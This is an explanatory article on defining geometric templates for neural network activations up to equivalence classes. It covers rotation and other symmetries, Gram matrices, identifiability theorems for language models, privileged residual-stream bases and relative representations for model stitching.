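# Geometric templates for neural network activations defined up to an equivalence class

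## What does it mean to define a template up to an equivalence class?

A geometric template is an arrangement of points that researchers either compare with a neural network's internal activations or use as a target in training. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation. Training determines these numbers, and nobody decides beforehand what they stand for. In a trained network, the activations are points scattered through a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A template specifies a known shape for these points, such as the twelve months on a ring in calendar order, or the colour red on an axis chosen before training.

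The activations of one layer on n inputs form a matrix X with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per dimension. The template is another matrix, T, also with n rows, where row i gives the position where input i (or the concept it stands for) should lie. Comparing X and T requires a correspondence, which means knowing which row of X belongs with which row of T. Maiorca (2026) builds a doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, on this notion and counts the case where two models process identical inputs as its strongest form. For a template of concepts, the correspondence usually comes from weaker information, such as labels that mark which inputs are about January.

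Some researchers take a finished model and score how close X comes to T, where T is often just the activations of another model. A bad choice of T then makes the score misleading but doesn't change the model. Others add the distance between X and T to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the template reshapes the network, including through any arbitrary choices in T. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) trains a small colour autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) so that "red" lands on the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), which is a fixed-coordinate template. *LACE* (2026), which concerns robot vision, also trains towards a target, but it penalises only changes in the pairwise similarities between image features, measured against a slowly updated copy of the same network, so no feature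 has to point in a particular direction.

### Same function, different numbers

Fixed coordinates are a poor basis for a template because two networks can give the same output for every input even when every number in their activations differs. Suppose a layer produces the activation h, a row of numbers, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If we replace h with hA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, the next layer computes hAA⁻¹W, which still equals hW. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) discusses this argument in asking what a comparison of two networks should ignore.

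Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, measured how large the discrepancy gets. He rotated 896-dimensional activations from layer 12 of a small language model step by step. The squared difference between original and rotated activations, averaged over inputs, rose from zero to about 11,000 a tenth of the way along and to about 700,000 at the full rotation. CKA, a score that reaches 1 when two sets of points have the same shape up to rotation and size, necessarily stayed at 1 throughout because rotation cannot affect it. A coordinate-by-coordinate template would therefore impose a penalty of about 700,000 for a change that the next layer's weights can cancel completely.

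Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow fewer such changes. Many layers read from one shared running vector, the residual stream, so all of them have to compensate for a change to it. Normalisation steps that learn a separate gain for each coordinate also make the coordinate axes different from other directions. Han therefore treats the full set of rotations as an approximation for transformers, exact only for a smaller set of changes. Identifiability theorems address the wider question of when a model's outputs determine its internal representation.

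Networks end up in different coordinates in practice. Maiorca shows five autoencoders trained separately on the same images of handwritten digits. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which points vary most. When he fits it to each autoencoder separately, the five pictures are nearly the same. When he fits it only to the first and applies the result to the others, the pictures no longer line up. These pictures leave out all but the leading directions, so they show agreement only in broad shape.

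### What a class keeps

To define a template T up to an equivalence class, we choose a set of transformations and accept any arrangement they can turn T into, rather than only T itself. These arrangements form an equivalence class, and all of them satisfy the template equally well. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, formally defines two sets of activations as equivalent when some transformation in the chosen set maps one onto the other.

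The set of transformations must be a mathematical group. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) list the conditions: the set contains the transformation that does nothing, applying any two members in turn gives another member, and each member has its inverse in the set. Without inverses, arrangement A could count as the same as arrangement B without B counting as the same as A. Williams and colleagues borrow the idea from statistical shape analysis, where a "shape" is what remains of a set of landmarks after ignoring position, size and rotation.

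An invariant is a quantity that has the same value for every member of a class. For example, rotating the two-dimensional activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) anticlockwise by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Every point has new coordinates, but the inner product of each pair, found by multiplying the two points coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results, stays the same. The table of all these products is the Gram matrix, XXᵀ, and its rows are (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) both before and after the rotation. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths, its zeros mean right angles, and the −1 in the corner means that the first and third points lie in opposite directions.

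Orthogonal transformations, the matrices Q with QQᵀ = I, are rotations, reflections and combinations of the two. Rotation is only one of the differences we can choose to ignore. The choices below run from strict to loose, with the three points as a running example.

| What may change | What survives | What remains of the three points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical coordinates) | Every number | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) |
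| The order of the axes (permutation) | Each neuron's list of responses, but not its position in the vector | The same, or (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) |
| Rotation and reflection (orthogonal) | Lengths, angles, distances, the Gram matrix | Two unit vectors at right angles and the opposite of the first |
| Orthogonal plus uniform scale | Angles and ratios of distances | The same figure at any size |
| Any invertible linear map | Linear relations between points | The third is still the opposite of the first; the right angle is gone |
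| Anything that keeps the order of distances | Which pairs are closer than which | Two equal sides and a longer one |
| Anything that keeps neighbours | The identity of each point's nearest neighbours | Both outer points have the middle one as nearest neighbour |
| Anything that keeps topology | Clusters, loops and holes | One cluster, no loop |

Allowing only permutations suits researchers who study single neurons. Williams and colleagues call this one-to-one matching of neurons the most stringent notion of similarity, and *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends it to networks with different numbers of neurons. The ladder omits translation, a common change that adds the same vector to every activation. Translation preserves all distances between activations but changes the Gram matrix, so researchers usually subtract the mean activation first.

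Defining a template up to invertible linear maps is useless in wide layers, even though the next layer can absorb any such map. Suppose a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the activations X are linearly independent. Then some invertible matrix maps X onto any other linearly independent set of the same size, and Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score invariant to such maps gives the same result for all these sets. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, any two random sets of points would usually be equivalent. This equivalence class also discards the relative size of different directions, which Kornblith and colleagues find to be similar in networks trained from different random starts.

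Beyond uniform scaling, the equivalence class can be loosened to allow either any invertible linear map or any change that preserves the order of distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that measures based on the order of distances are unchanged by rotation, uniform scaling and shifts, but not by invertible linear maps in general. For example, the point (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2), but stretching the horizontal axis threefold reverses that order. Conversely, moving three points on a line from 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 1 and 10 preserves the order of all distances, but no linear map can do this, even with a shift added. Neither class therefore contains the other, and each discards information that the other keeps.

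Arrangements with the same distance order, nearest neighbours or topology also form equivalence classes. For example, if arrangement A has the same nearest neighbours as B, and B has the same nearest neighbours as C, then A has the same nearest neighbours as C. No group of linear maps defines these classes, so there is no matrix Q to solve for and apply. The match must be exact, because "shares 80 per cent of its neighbours with" does not define an equivalence class. If A and C each share 80 per cent of their neighbours with B, they may share only 60 per cent with each other.

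The topological measures that Klabunde and colleagues survey change under invertible linear maps, even though an ideal circle stays a loop however it is stretched. A finite set of points has loops only once we join the points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, and stretching the space changes which points we join.

### Equal Gram matrices mean one rotation

An invariant can take the same value on different equivalence classes. For example, the sum of all squared lengths is invariant under rotation, but it can be the same for a ring of points and a shapeless cluster. The Gram matrix distinguishes all the classes, because two n-by-d matrices X and Y have the same Gram matrix exactly when Y = XQ for some orthogonal matrix Q.

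One half takes a line. If Y = XQ, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

For the other half, suppose that XXᵀ = YYᵀ. For any row of weights a, send aX, the weighted sum of the rows of X, to aY, the sum of the rows of Y with the same weights. Their squared lengths, aXXᵀaᵀ and aYYᵀaᵀ, are equal. The rule is consistent because if two rows of weights give the same point from X, their difference gives a sum of length zero from X and therefore from Y, so they also give the same point from Y. This defines a linear, length-preserving map from the span of the rows of X onto the span of the rows of Y. The two spans have the same dimension, so the spaces at right angles to them do too. Any linear, length-preserving map between those spaces completes Q.

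So a constraint on all pairwise inner products determines a set of points up to rotation and reflection. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) uses this kind of constraint in distillation, where a student model is trained to imitate a teacher. It penalizes the difference between the two models' Gram matrices. A Gram matrix is n × n whatever the layer's width, so the models can differ in width, but a narrower student can match the teacher's matrix exactly only if the teacher's points span no more dimensions than the student has.

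The lemma also predicts how some trained systems behave. *Do Words Matter?* (Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that find defects in images by scoring image patches along fixed directions, which come from text descriptions of "normal" and "abnormal" objects. One trainable adapter serves many product categories, each with its own direction. Rotating all the directions together and retraining the adapter changed nothing, as the lemma implies, because the adapter can learn the same rotation. Rotating the directions separately changes their Gram matrix, which no single rotation can undo. On one industrial benchmark, spreading the directions apart in this way raised the standard ranking score for images by 5.6 per cent. The lemma doesn't predict this gain, only that equal results are no longer guaranteed. The guarantee also doesn't hold for an adapter that is frozen after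 training, because it can't learn the new rotation.

### How much a fixed template settles for no reason

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, it takes 8,189 parameters to place a flat ring of months with a given radius around the origin. January's direction is a unit vector with 4,096 coordinates, so it has 4,095 free parameters. April is a quarter of the way round the ring, so its direction must also be a unit vector and be at right angles to January's, which leaves 4,094. These two directions determine the positions of the other ten months, so the total is 4,095 + 4,094 = 8,189.

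A template defined up to rotation leaves free all 8,189 parameters that fixing the ring's coordinates would set. It specifies only the Gram matrix, whose entries for a ring of radius 1 are about 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart and −1 for pairs such as January and July. If the centre and the radius do not matter either, another 4,097 parameters become free. In general, fixing the coordinates of a shape that spans r of the d dimensions sets rd − r(r + 1)/2 parameters, which rises to 40,905 for a ten-dimensional template in the same space.

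These numbers count the arbitrary choices in a fixed-coordinate template, which have nothing to do with months. They are a poor measure of how much those choices would harm the network, since one with plenty of spare dimensions might satisfy all 8,189 with almost no loss in performance.

### Two demands on a class

An equivalence class has to cover the differences that occur in practice between models. If two training runs of one network differ by a rotation, and the template allows only a reordering of axes, a researcher who compares them will report a difference that doesn't affect what the networks compute. A researcher who trains a network towards the template will change it unnecessarily.

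The class also has to keep the information a reader needs, which limits how broad it can be. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating rotated versions as equivalent makes no sense there, because the axes are what make the embeddings interpretable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), however, argues that the basic unit of interpretation need not be a single direction and that researchers should recover whole geometric structures instead. On that view, a ring of months defined up to rotation keeps the most important information, that the months form a cycle and which month follows which. But it isn't enough to identify a single activation as January. In the Gram matrix of an evenly spaced ring, every month has the same pattern of inner products with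 the others, so researchers need the activations of at least two labelled months, such as January and April, to work out the positions of the rest.

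## Which differences in coordinates does training leave open?

The usual training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it leaves open any change of coordinates that later weights can cancel. These changes vary with the activations' location in the network and are easiest to work out at the output layer.

### The output layer

A language model ends by giving a score, or logit, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes a vector f(x) from the text x, stores a vector g(y) for each token y, and uses the inner product f(x)·g(y) as the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

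p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

For any invertible matrix A, we can replace f(x) with Af(x) and g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, without changing any prediction. The new logit is f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y), which equals f(x)·g(y). For example, if f(x) is (2, 1) and two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their logits are 2 and 1. Doubling the first coordinate of f(x) and halving the first coordinate of both token vectors gives (4, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the logits are still 2 and 1. Adding the same vector to every g(y) also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it changes all the logits for a given text by the same amount.

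Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved a converse in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*: if two models of this form give the same probabilities for every input, and one further condition holds, a single invertible linear map turns the first model's f into the second's.

The proof starts from the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). This number must be the same for two models with equal probabilities. If f(x) has M coordinates, we choose M pairs of tokens and put the differences g(a) − g(b) into the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and if both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = L′⁻ᵀLᵀf(x). The matrix L′⁻ᵀLᵀ doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map takes f(x) to f′(x) for every input.

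The further condition, called diversity, is that M such pairs exist, which requires at least M + 1 labels. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 coordinates cannot meet this condition. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, therefore consider the condition easy to satisfy for language models. They also state the full theorem, in which the differences between token vectors transform by the inverse transpose.

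The theorem covers all inputs, and there are far more inputs than dimensions. An invertible linear relation between two models therefore constrains how their activations can differ, unlike in the earlier case where a layer had at least as many dimensions as there were inputs. But it doesn't fix the angles between activations. If the activations for January and April are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, they could be (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) in another model with identical predictions, about 63 degrees apart instead of 90.

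The theorem covers only the last layer because its proof relies on the inner product of f(x) with the token vectors. Earlier activations pass through nonlinear steps before the output, and two networks can compute the same f(x) in different ways. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. The models were more alike at the last layer than at any of three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test it directly, since the four models don't make identical predictions.

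### Inside a transformer

We can rotate the residual stream by applying the rotation in every weight matrix that writes to it and undoing it in every matrix that reads from it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, calls this a coupled rotation.

The normalisation steps restrict the change of coordinates to a rotation. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is its length divided by √d. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. Stretching one axis changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and no fixed weight matrix can correct for that. Enlarging the whole stream is harmless because RMSNorm divides the enlargement out (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

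RMSNorm usually then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) states that a rotation G must therefore keep Gᵀdiag(γ)G diagonal for the gains γ at every layer. If the gains all differ, G can only reorder the axes and flip their signs. However, we can multiply the gains into the next weight matrix without changing what the network computes, and then every rotation is possible again. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for compressing language models, rely on this. LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation must leave that direction in place.

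RMSNorm also strengthens the linear identifiability theorem. Once the gains are part of the token vectors, f(x) has length √d for every input. A matrix A that relates two such models must preserve these lengths, and if the inputs are varied enough, only an orthogonal matrix does. Two models that end in RMSNorm and agree on every prediction therefore differ by a rotation or reflection at that point, so January and April, for example, must be equally far apart in both.

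Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, allow more freedom. A head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their inner product determines how much the first token draws on the second. As in the output layer, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix leaves the inner product unchanged if the keys are multiplied by that matrix's inverse transpose. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this symmetry. Many current models restrict it by using rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. A change to the queries must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds that the only rotations that meet this condition are those that rotate each pair separately.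 For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 64 free angles, whereas a general rotation has 8,128.

The head then takes a weighted average of value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix. Averaging doesn't mix coordinates, so the output matrix can undo any invertible linear change to the values. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the head's output identifies only the product of the value and output matrices. A template for value vectors would therefore have to accept any invertible linear map, so it could capture little of their geometry. Attention scores are a better target, because the changes to queries and keys that training leaves open don't affect them. Swapping whole heads is also a symmetry, a discrete one that *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats separately from the continuous ones.

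The MLP blocks, which process each token separately, allow far fewer changes of coordinates. They apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, or neuron, individually. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, (1, −1) becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The order of the two steps changes the result, so adjusting the surrounding weights can't compensate for the rotation. It can compensate for a reordering of the neurons, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that each MLP block can have its own order. In the residual stream, by contrast, *GradMetaNet* (2025) notes that all layers must share one reordering. ReLU networks allow one more change, multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number and dividing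 its outgoing weights by the same number.

Given the architecture, it is reasonable for a template to assign concepts to individual MLP neurons, up to their order and perhaps their scale. The same template would be arbitrary in the residual stream unless training gives the axes a special role.

### Axes that training prefers

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the coordinate axes of the residual stream had a special role in the transformer they studied. Otherwise, a strong feature would usually be spread over many coordinates. In their model, which had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The kurtosis of the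 residual stream's coordinates was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same activations.

They then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates left the extreme values in place. Randomly rotating the trained model's weights barely affected its loss, so the model doesn't need these particular axes to work. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The extreme values disappeared from the stream but still occurred in the coordinates in which the layers compute. When they used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream, the extreme values nearly disappeared there too. Both rotated models trained about as well as the original.

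Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute the special role of the coordinate axes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats those axes differently from other directions. Caples and Neuhaus, who took up the question on the forum LessWrong, describe this explanation as a hypothesis reached by ruling out others.

A template defined up to rotation can be too loose for the residual stream, because it treats a trained model and a randomly rotated copy as the same, although their coordinates have very different statistics. It is less clear how much a reader loses by ignoring this difference, because high kurtosis doesn't show that a coordinate represents a concept or that a second training run would put the same concept on the same axis.

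### When outputs only nearly match

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the identifiability theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Nielsen and colleagues prove that even when two models' outputs are nearly equal as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the relation between their activations may not be nearly linear.

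A counterexample with more labels than dimensions shows that two models can give nearly the same probabilities even when their activations f(x) are far from linearly related. In the first model, all label vectors have the same length ρ, and each f(x) is closest in angle to the vector of the label it predicts. The second model shuffles the vectors among the labels and moves each f(x), keeping its length and its angle to its predicted label's vector. For a suitable shuffle, no linear map relates the two models' activations. As ρ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the same label for each input, so their KL divergence approaches zero, although f does not change in either model. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related activations, never exceeded 0.001.

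The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist if the networks are flexible enough and the label vectors can be any length, but not that training finds them. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in two image classifiers with 10 classes and only two-dimensional activations. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other, and the average correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between these models was about 1.1, which isn't small, and ten clusters in a plane have few possible neighbours. The example shows that models with similar accuracy can arrange their clusters differently, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

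KL divergence misses these differences because it gives very little weight to improbable labels. A language model might give one unsuitable token a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion. Swapping them barely affects the divergence, but the two logits differ by about 7, and moving f(x) or the token vectors far enough to produce that difference can change the geometry considerably. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare logits directly. After shifting the logits for each input so that they average zero, they define the squared logit distance d² as the squared difference between the two models' logits, summed over labels and averaged over inputs. For activations of dimension m, they prove that

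average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. It measures how much the logits vary along the weakest of their m main directions, and the bound requires it to be above zero. If it is tiny, even a small logit distance guarantees nothing.

A high canonical correlation for f doesn't ensure that the label vectors transform by the matching inverse transpose, so the 2026 paper also defines a dissimilarity that includes them. It uses the label vectors to find the map between the models, as in the proof of the theorem, and averages the remaining error in f over all choices of labels. With k labels, this dissimilarity is at most √(2m/(k − 1)) · d/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of any matrix L built from m differences to a common label. This is the smallest factor by which any such L stretches a vector.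 The bound assumes that every such L is invertible, which is a stronger requirement than diversity. With tens of thousands of tokens, some L will probably have a very small singular value, which makes the bound loose.

If both models give every label a probability of at least τ, where τ is below one third, then a small KL divergence limits the logit distance d through the bound d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL. When τ is one in a million, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 760 million. With 50,000 logits, the bound would then allow an average discrepancy of nearly 4 per logit even at a divergence of 0.001.

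The same paper tests the difference in distillation. On an artificial task with seven classes, students trained to minimise KL divergence were as accurate as their teachers (99.9 per cent), but their average correlation with them was only 0.58, compared with 0.999 for students trained to match logits. On bird images, a linear classifier could read an attribute such as crest colour from the teachers' activations, but it scored only slightly above chance on those of the KL-trained students. On both tasks, however, the logit-trained students also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the gap may come from easier optimisation instead of from what a small KL divergence fails to control.

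### Measurements on pre-trained models

All of these bounds concern the last layer, but Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a result for earlier layers in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They call activations statistically identifiable when retraining a model gives the same activations up to some class of transformations, and structurally identifiable when the activations match the real factors behind the data, such as an object's position and colour. Aligning two models requires only statistical identifiability, while a template meant to describe the world needs something closer to structural identifiability.

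Their main theorem assumes that training reaches the best possible loss and that this determines the network's outputs. If the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the output, stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then two training runs agree at that layer up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most c√(2L + L²)Δ, where c and Δ don't depend on the model. When L is zero, both runs' activations have the same shape as the outputs, and therefore as each other. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, since the square root is already 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to test in practice. In small autoencoders where they could control it, two runs became more alike as L fell.

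Another experiment measured how well different transformations align pairs of existing models. The pairs were two training runs of the small language model Pythia-160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders (networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of an image), and two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18. The errors below are average distances between matched activations, divided by the largest distance between any two activations.

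| Pair | Reordered axes and flipped signs | Rotation and scale | Any linear map | ICA | Share of the gap ICA closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

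The table doesn't show that GPT-type models and masked autoencoders need different classes of map. Nelson and colleagues take its results as confirmation of the theory, which predicts linear alignment for GPT-type models and rigid alignment (rotation, here with a scale factor) for masked autoencoders. The errors under the predicted maps are similar, at 0.131 for Pythia with a linear map and 0.109 and 0.104 for the autoencoders with a rotation. But allowing any linear map instead of a rotation reduces the error by only 13 per cent for Pythia, compared with 67 and 54 per cent for the autoencoders, so if anything, rotation comes closer to being sufficient for the language model.

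Linear maps also have an advantage in this comparison because they include all rotations. The more flexible linear fit should have a lower error whatever the true relation is. The activations also came from the models' own training data. Without a score for unrelated models, it is hard to say whether 0.15 is a good result.

In the first column, pairing up the coordinates of two models always leaves a larger error than rotating them, so the runs don't simply store the same features on differently numbered axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) separately finds axes for each model along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. It needs no correspondence between the models until the last step, which pairs their axes. In theory, it reduces an unknown linear map to a reordering and some sign changes. In the measurements, it closes 25 to 59 per cent of the gap in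 error between reordering and rotation, and does worst on the language model.

The axes that ICA finds can still be useful. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, then trained decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time, to detect whether a gene had been altered. For all six genes, ICA axes scored 0.004 to 0.025 higher than axes from principal component analysis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random axes did worse than ICA axes every time. On four sets of images with known factors, ICA also raised the average score for how far each coordinate reflects a single factor, from 0.39 to 0.65. This is evidence of structural identifiability, but these scores are a best case because the researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings.

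### What the architecture allows and what training does

An architecture's symmetries are changes we could make to a finished network by hand, but trained models need not differ in all of these ways. Adam seems to favour the coordinate axes of the residual stream, although the stream could be rotated freely. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, is the same after a rotation but not after most stretches, so it favours some linearly equivalent models over others. That may help explain why a rotation does almost as well as a general linear map for the Pythia pair, though nobody has tested this explanation on those models.

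Trained models can also differ in ways that no exact symmetry covers, since their outputs are never identical. The swapped clusters of trucks are one example. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that identifiability theory can't yet predict how often this happens. The theory assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible loss, and it leaves out the random starting weights and the course of training.

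Symmetry arguments can show that a template is too strict, because it would be violated by a change to the weights that leaves the model's outputs the same. For the residual stream, they rule out any template stricter than one defined up to rotation and uniform scale, unless preferred axes turn out to be consistent between training runs. Measurements of separately trained models are needed to tell whether a template defined this way is too loose, or still too strict for models that match only approximately.

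## How do relative representations work?

*Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes activations by angles, which rotation preserves, instead of by coordinates. We pick k inputs as anchors, fix their order, run them through the network and record their activations a₁, …, aₖ at the chosen layer. We then replace any other activation h with the list of its cosine similarities to the anchors, which is its relative representation:

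r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, aₖ)), where cos(h, a) = h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖).

The vector h = (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine similarities with the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the relative representation (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8). A 90-degree anticlockwise rotation moves h to (−4, 3) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but leaves the relative representation unchanged. Doubling the first coordinate of all three vectors moves h to (6, 4) and the first anchor to (2, 0), and changes the relative representation to about (0.83, 0.55). The equivalence class covers rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but not linear maps in general.

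The class doesn't cover translation either. Adding (1, 0) to all three original points gives a relative representation of about (0.71, 1). Moschella and colleagues rely on the network's normalisation to keep activations centred around zero, while some later versions of the method subtract the mean first. In one respect the class is wider than "rotation plus uniform scale", because the cosine doesn't depend on the length of any individual activation. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same relative representation when the anchors stay fixed.

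### Stitching one network to another

Moschella and colleagues wanted to reuse parts of trained networks. They split each network into an encoder, which produces the activations, and a decoder, which turns them into a class label or a rebuilt image. In zero-shot stitching, they trained a decoder on one encoder's relative representations and then ran it on another encoder's without further training. Only the anchors have to be matched across the two encoders, and they can be the same images or sentences paired with their translations. The encoders can have different widths because every relative representation has k numbers.

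A first test compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors, on about 20,000 shared words. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in relative coordinates with 300 random anchors. The words' neighbourhoods agreed less well. Their average Jaccard score, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, or about five or six shared neighbours out of ten. The 2022 paper describes these scores as the share of words whose neighbourhoods match exactly, but Maiorca's thesis corrects this to an average overlap. The thesis also reports that similarities between words before and after the conversion correlate at 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for Word2Vec, a measure of how well the conversion preserves each model's own geometry.

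For text classification, the researchers stitched together four pre-trained language models (two versions of BERT, plus ELECTRA and RoBERTa). The table gives F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | Original coordinates, own encoder | Original coordinates, stitched | Relative, own encoder | Relative, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
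| Encyclopedia topic (DBpedia) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Positive or negative review (Amazon) | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Fine-grained review rating (Amazon) | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Relative representations make stitching possible, but they don't make the models interchangeable. On these tasks, decoders scored 12 to 17 points lower when stitched to another encoder than with their own. The standard deviation for encyclopedia topics was 21 points, so some combinations did far worse than others. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, stitched models scored between 31 and 62, while the same decoders scored between 73 and 82 with their own encoders.

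The choice of anchors affected transfer between languages. A classifier trained on English reviews scored 82.8 on Spanish reviews when the anchors were machine-translated reviews, and 78.5 when they were parallel sentences from Wikipedia. In the original coordinates it scored 43.7, which is no better than guessing. Anchors from an unrelated domain can therefore work, provided the encoder represents them well.

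The method's drawbacks are clearer with autoencoders. Stitching in relative coordinates reduced their reconstruction error by a factor of 5 to 35, depending on the dataset and type of autoencoder, which is less than the "up to two orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. Training on relative coordinates also raised the error without any stitching, from 1.58 to 2.78 on average for ordinary autoencoders and from 2.84 to 5.22 for variational ones, which add random noise to their activations. In classification, the same change lowered scores by about 0.1 points on three image datasets, 2.2 points on the harder CIFAR-100 and at most about one point on three graph datasets. Moschella and colleagues conclude that training on relative representations does no general harm. The classification results support this, but in reconstruction the relative coordinates seem to drop details that the decoder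 needs.

### What the anchors decide

With too few anchors, relative representations don't determine the angles between activations. For example, with the single anchor (1, 0), the points (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have the relative representation 0.6. We can find how many anchors are enough by writing the relative representations as the matrix product XAᵀ, where the rows of X are the activations and the rows of A are the anchors, all divided by their lengths.

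Suppose a second model of the same width gives the same relative representations, so that X′A′ᵀ = XAᵀ, and the same similarities among the anchors, so that A′A′ᵀ = AAᵀ. The second equation implies A′ = AQ for some orthogonal matrix Q. Substituting this into the first equation gives (X′Qᵀ − X)Aᵀ = 0. If the anchors span the whole space, then X′Qᵀ = X, so X′ = XQ. In a d-dimensional layer, d linearly independent anchors therefore determine the directions of all activations up to a single rotation or reflection. For n inputs, this takes n × d similarities instead of the n × n in a full Gram matrix. Fewer anchors are enough if the activations lie in a smaller subspace that the anchors span.

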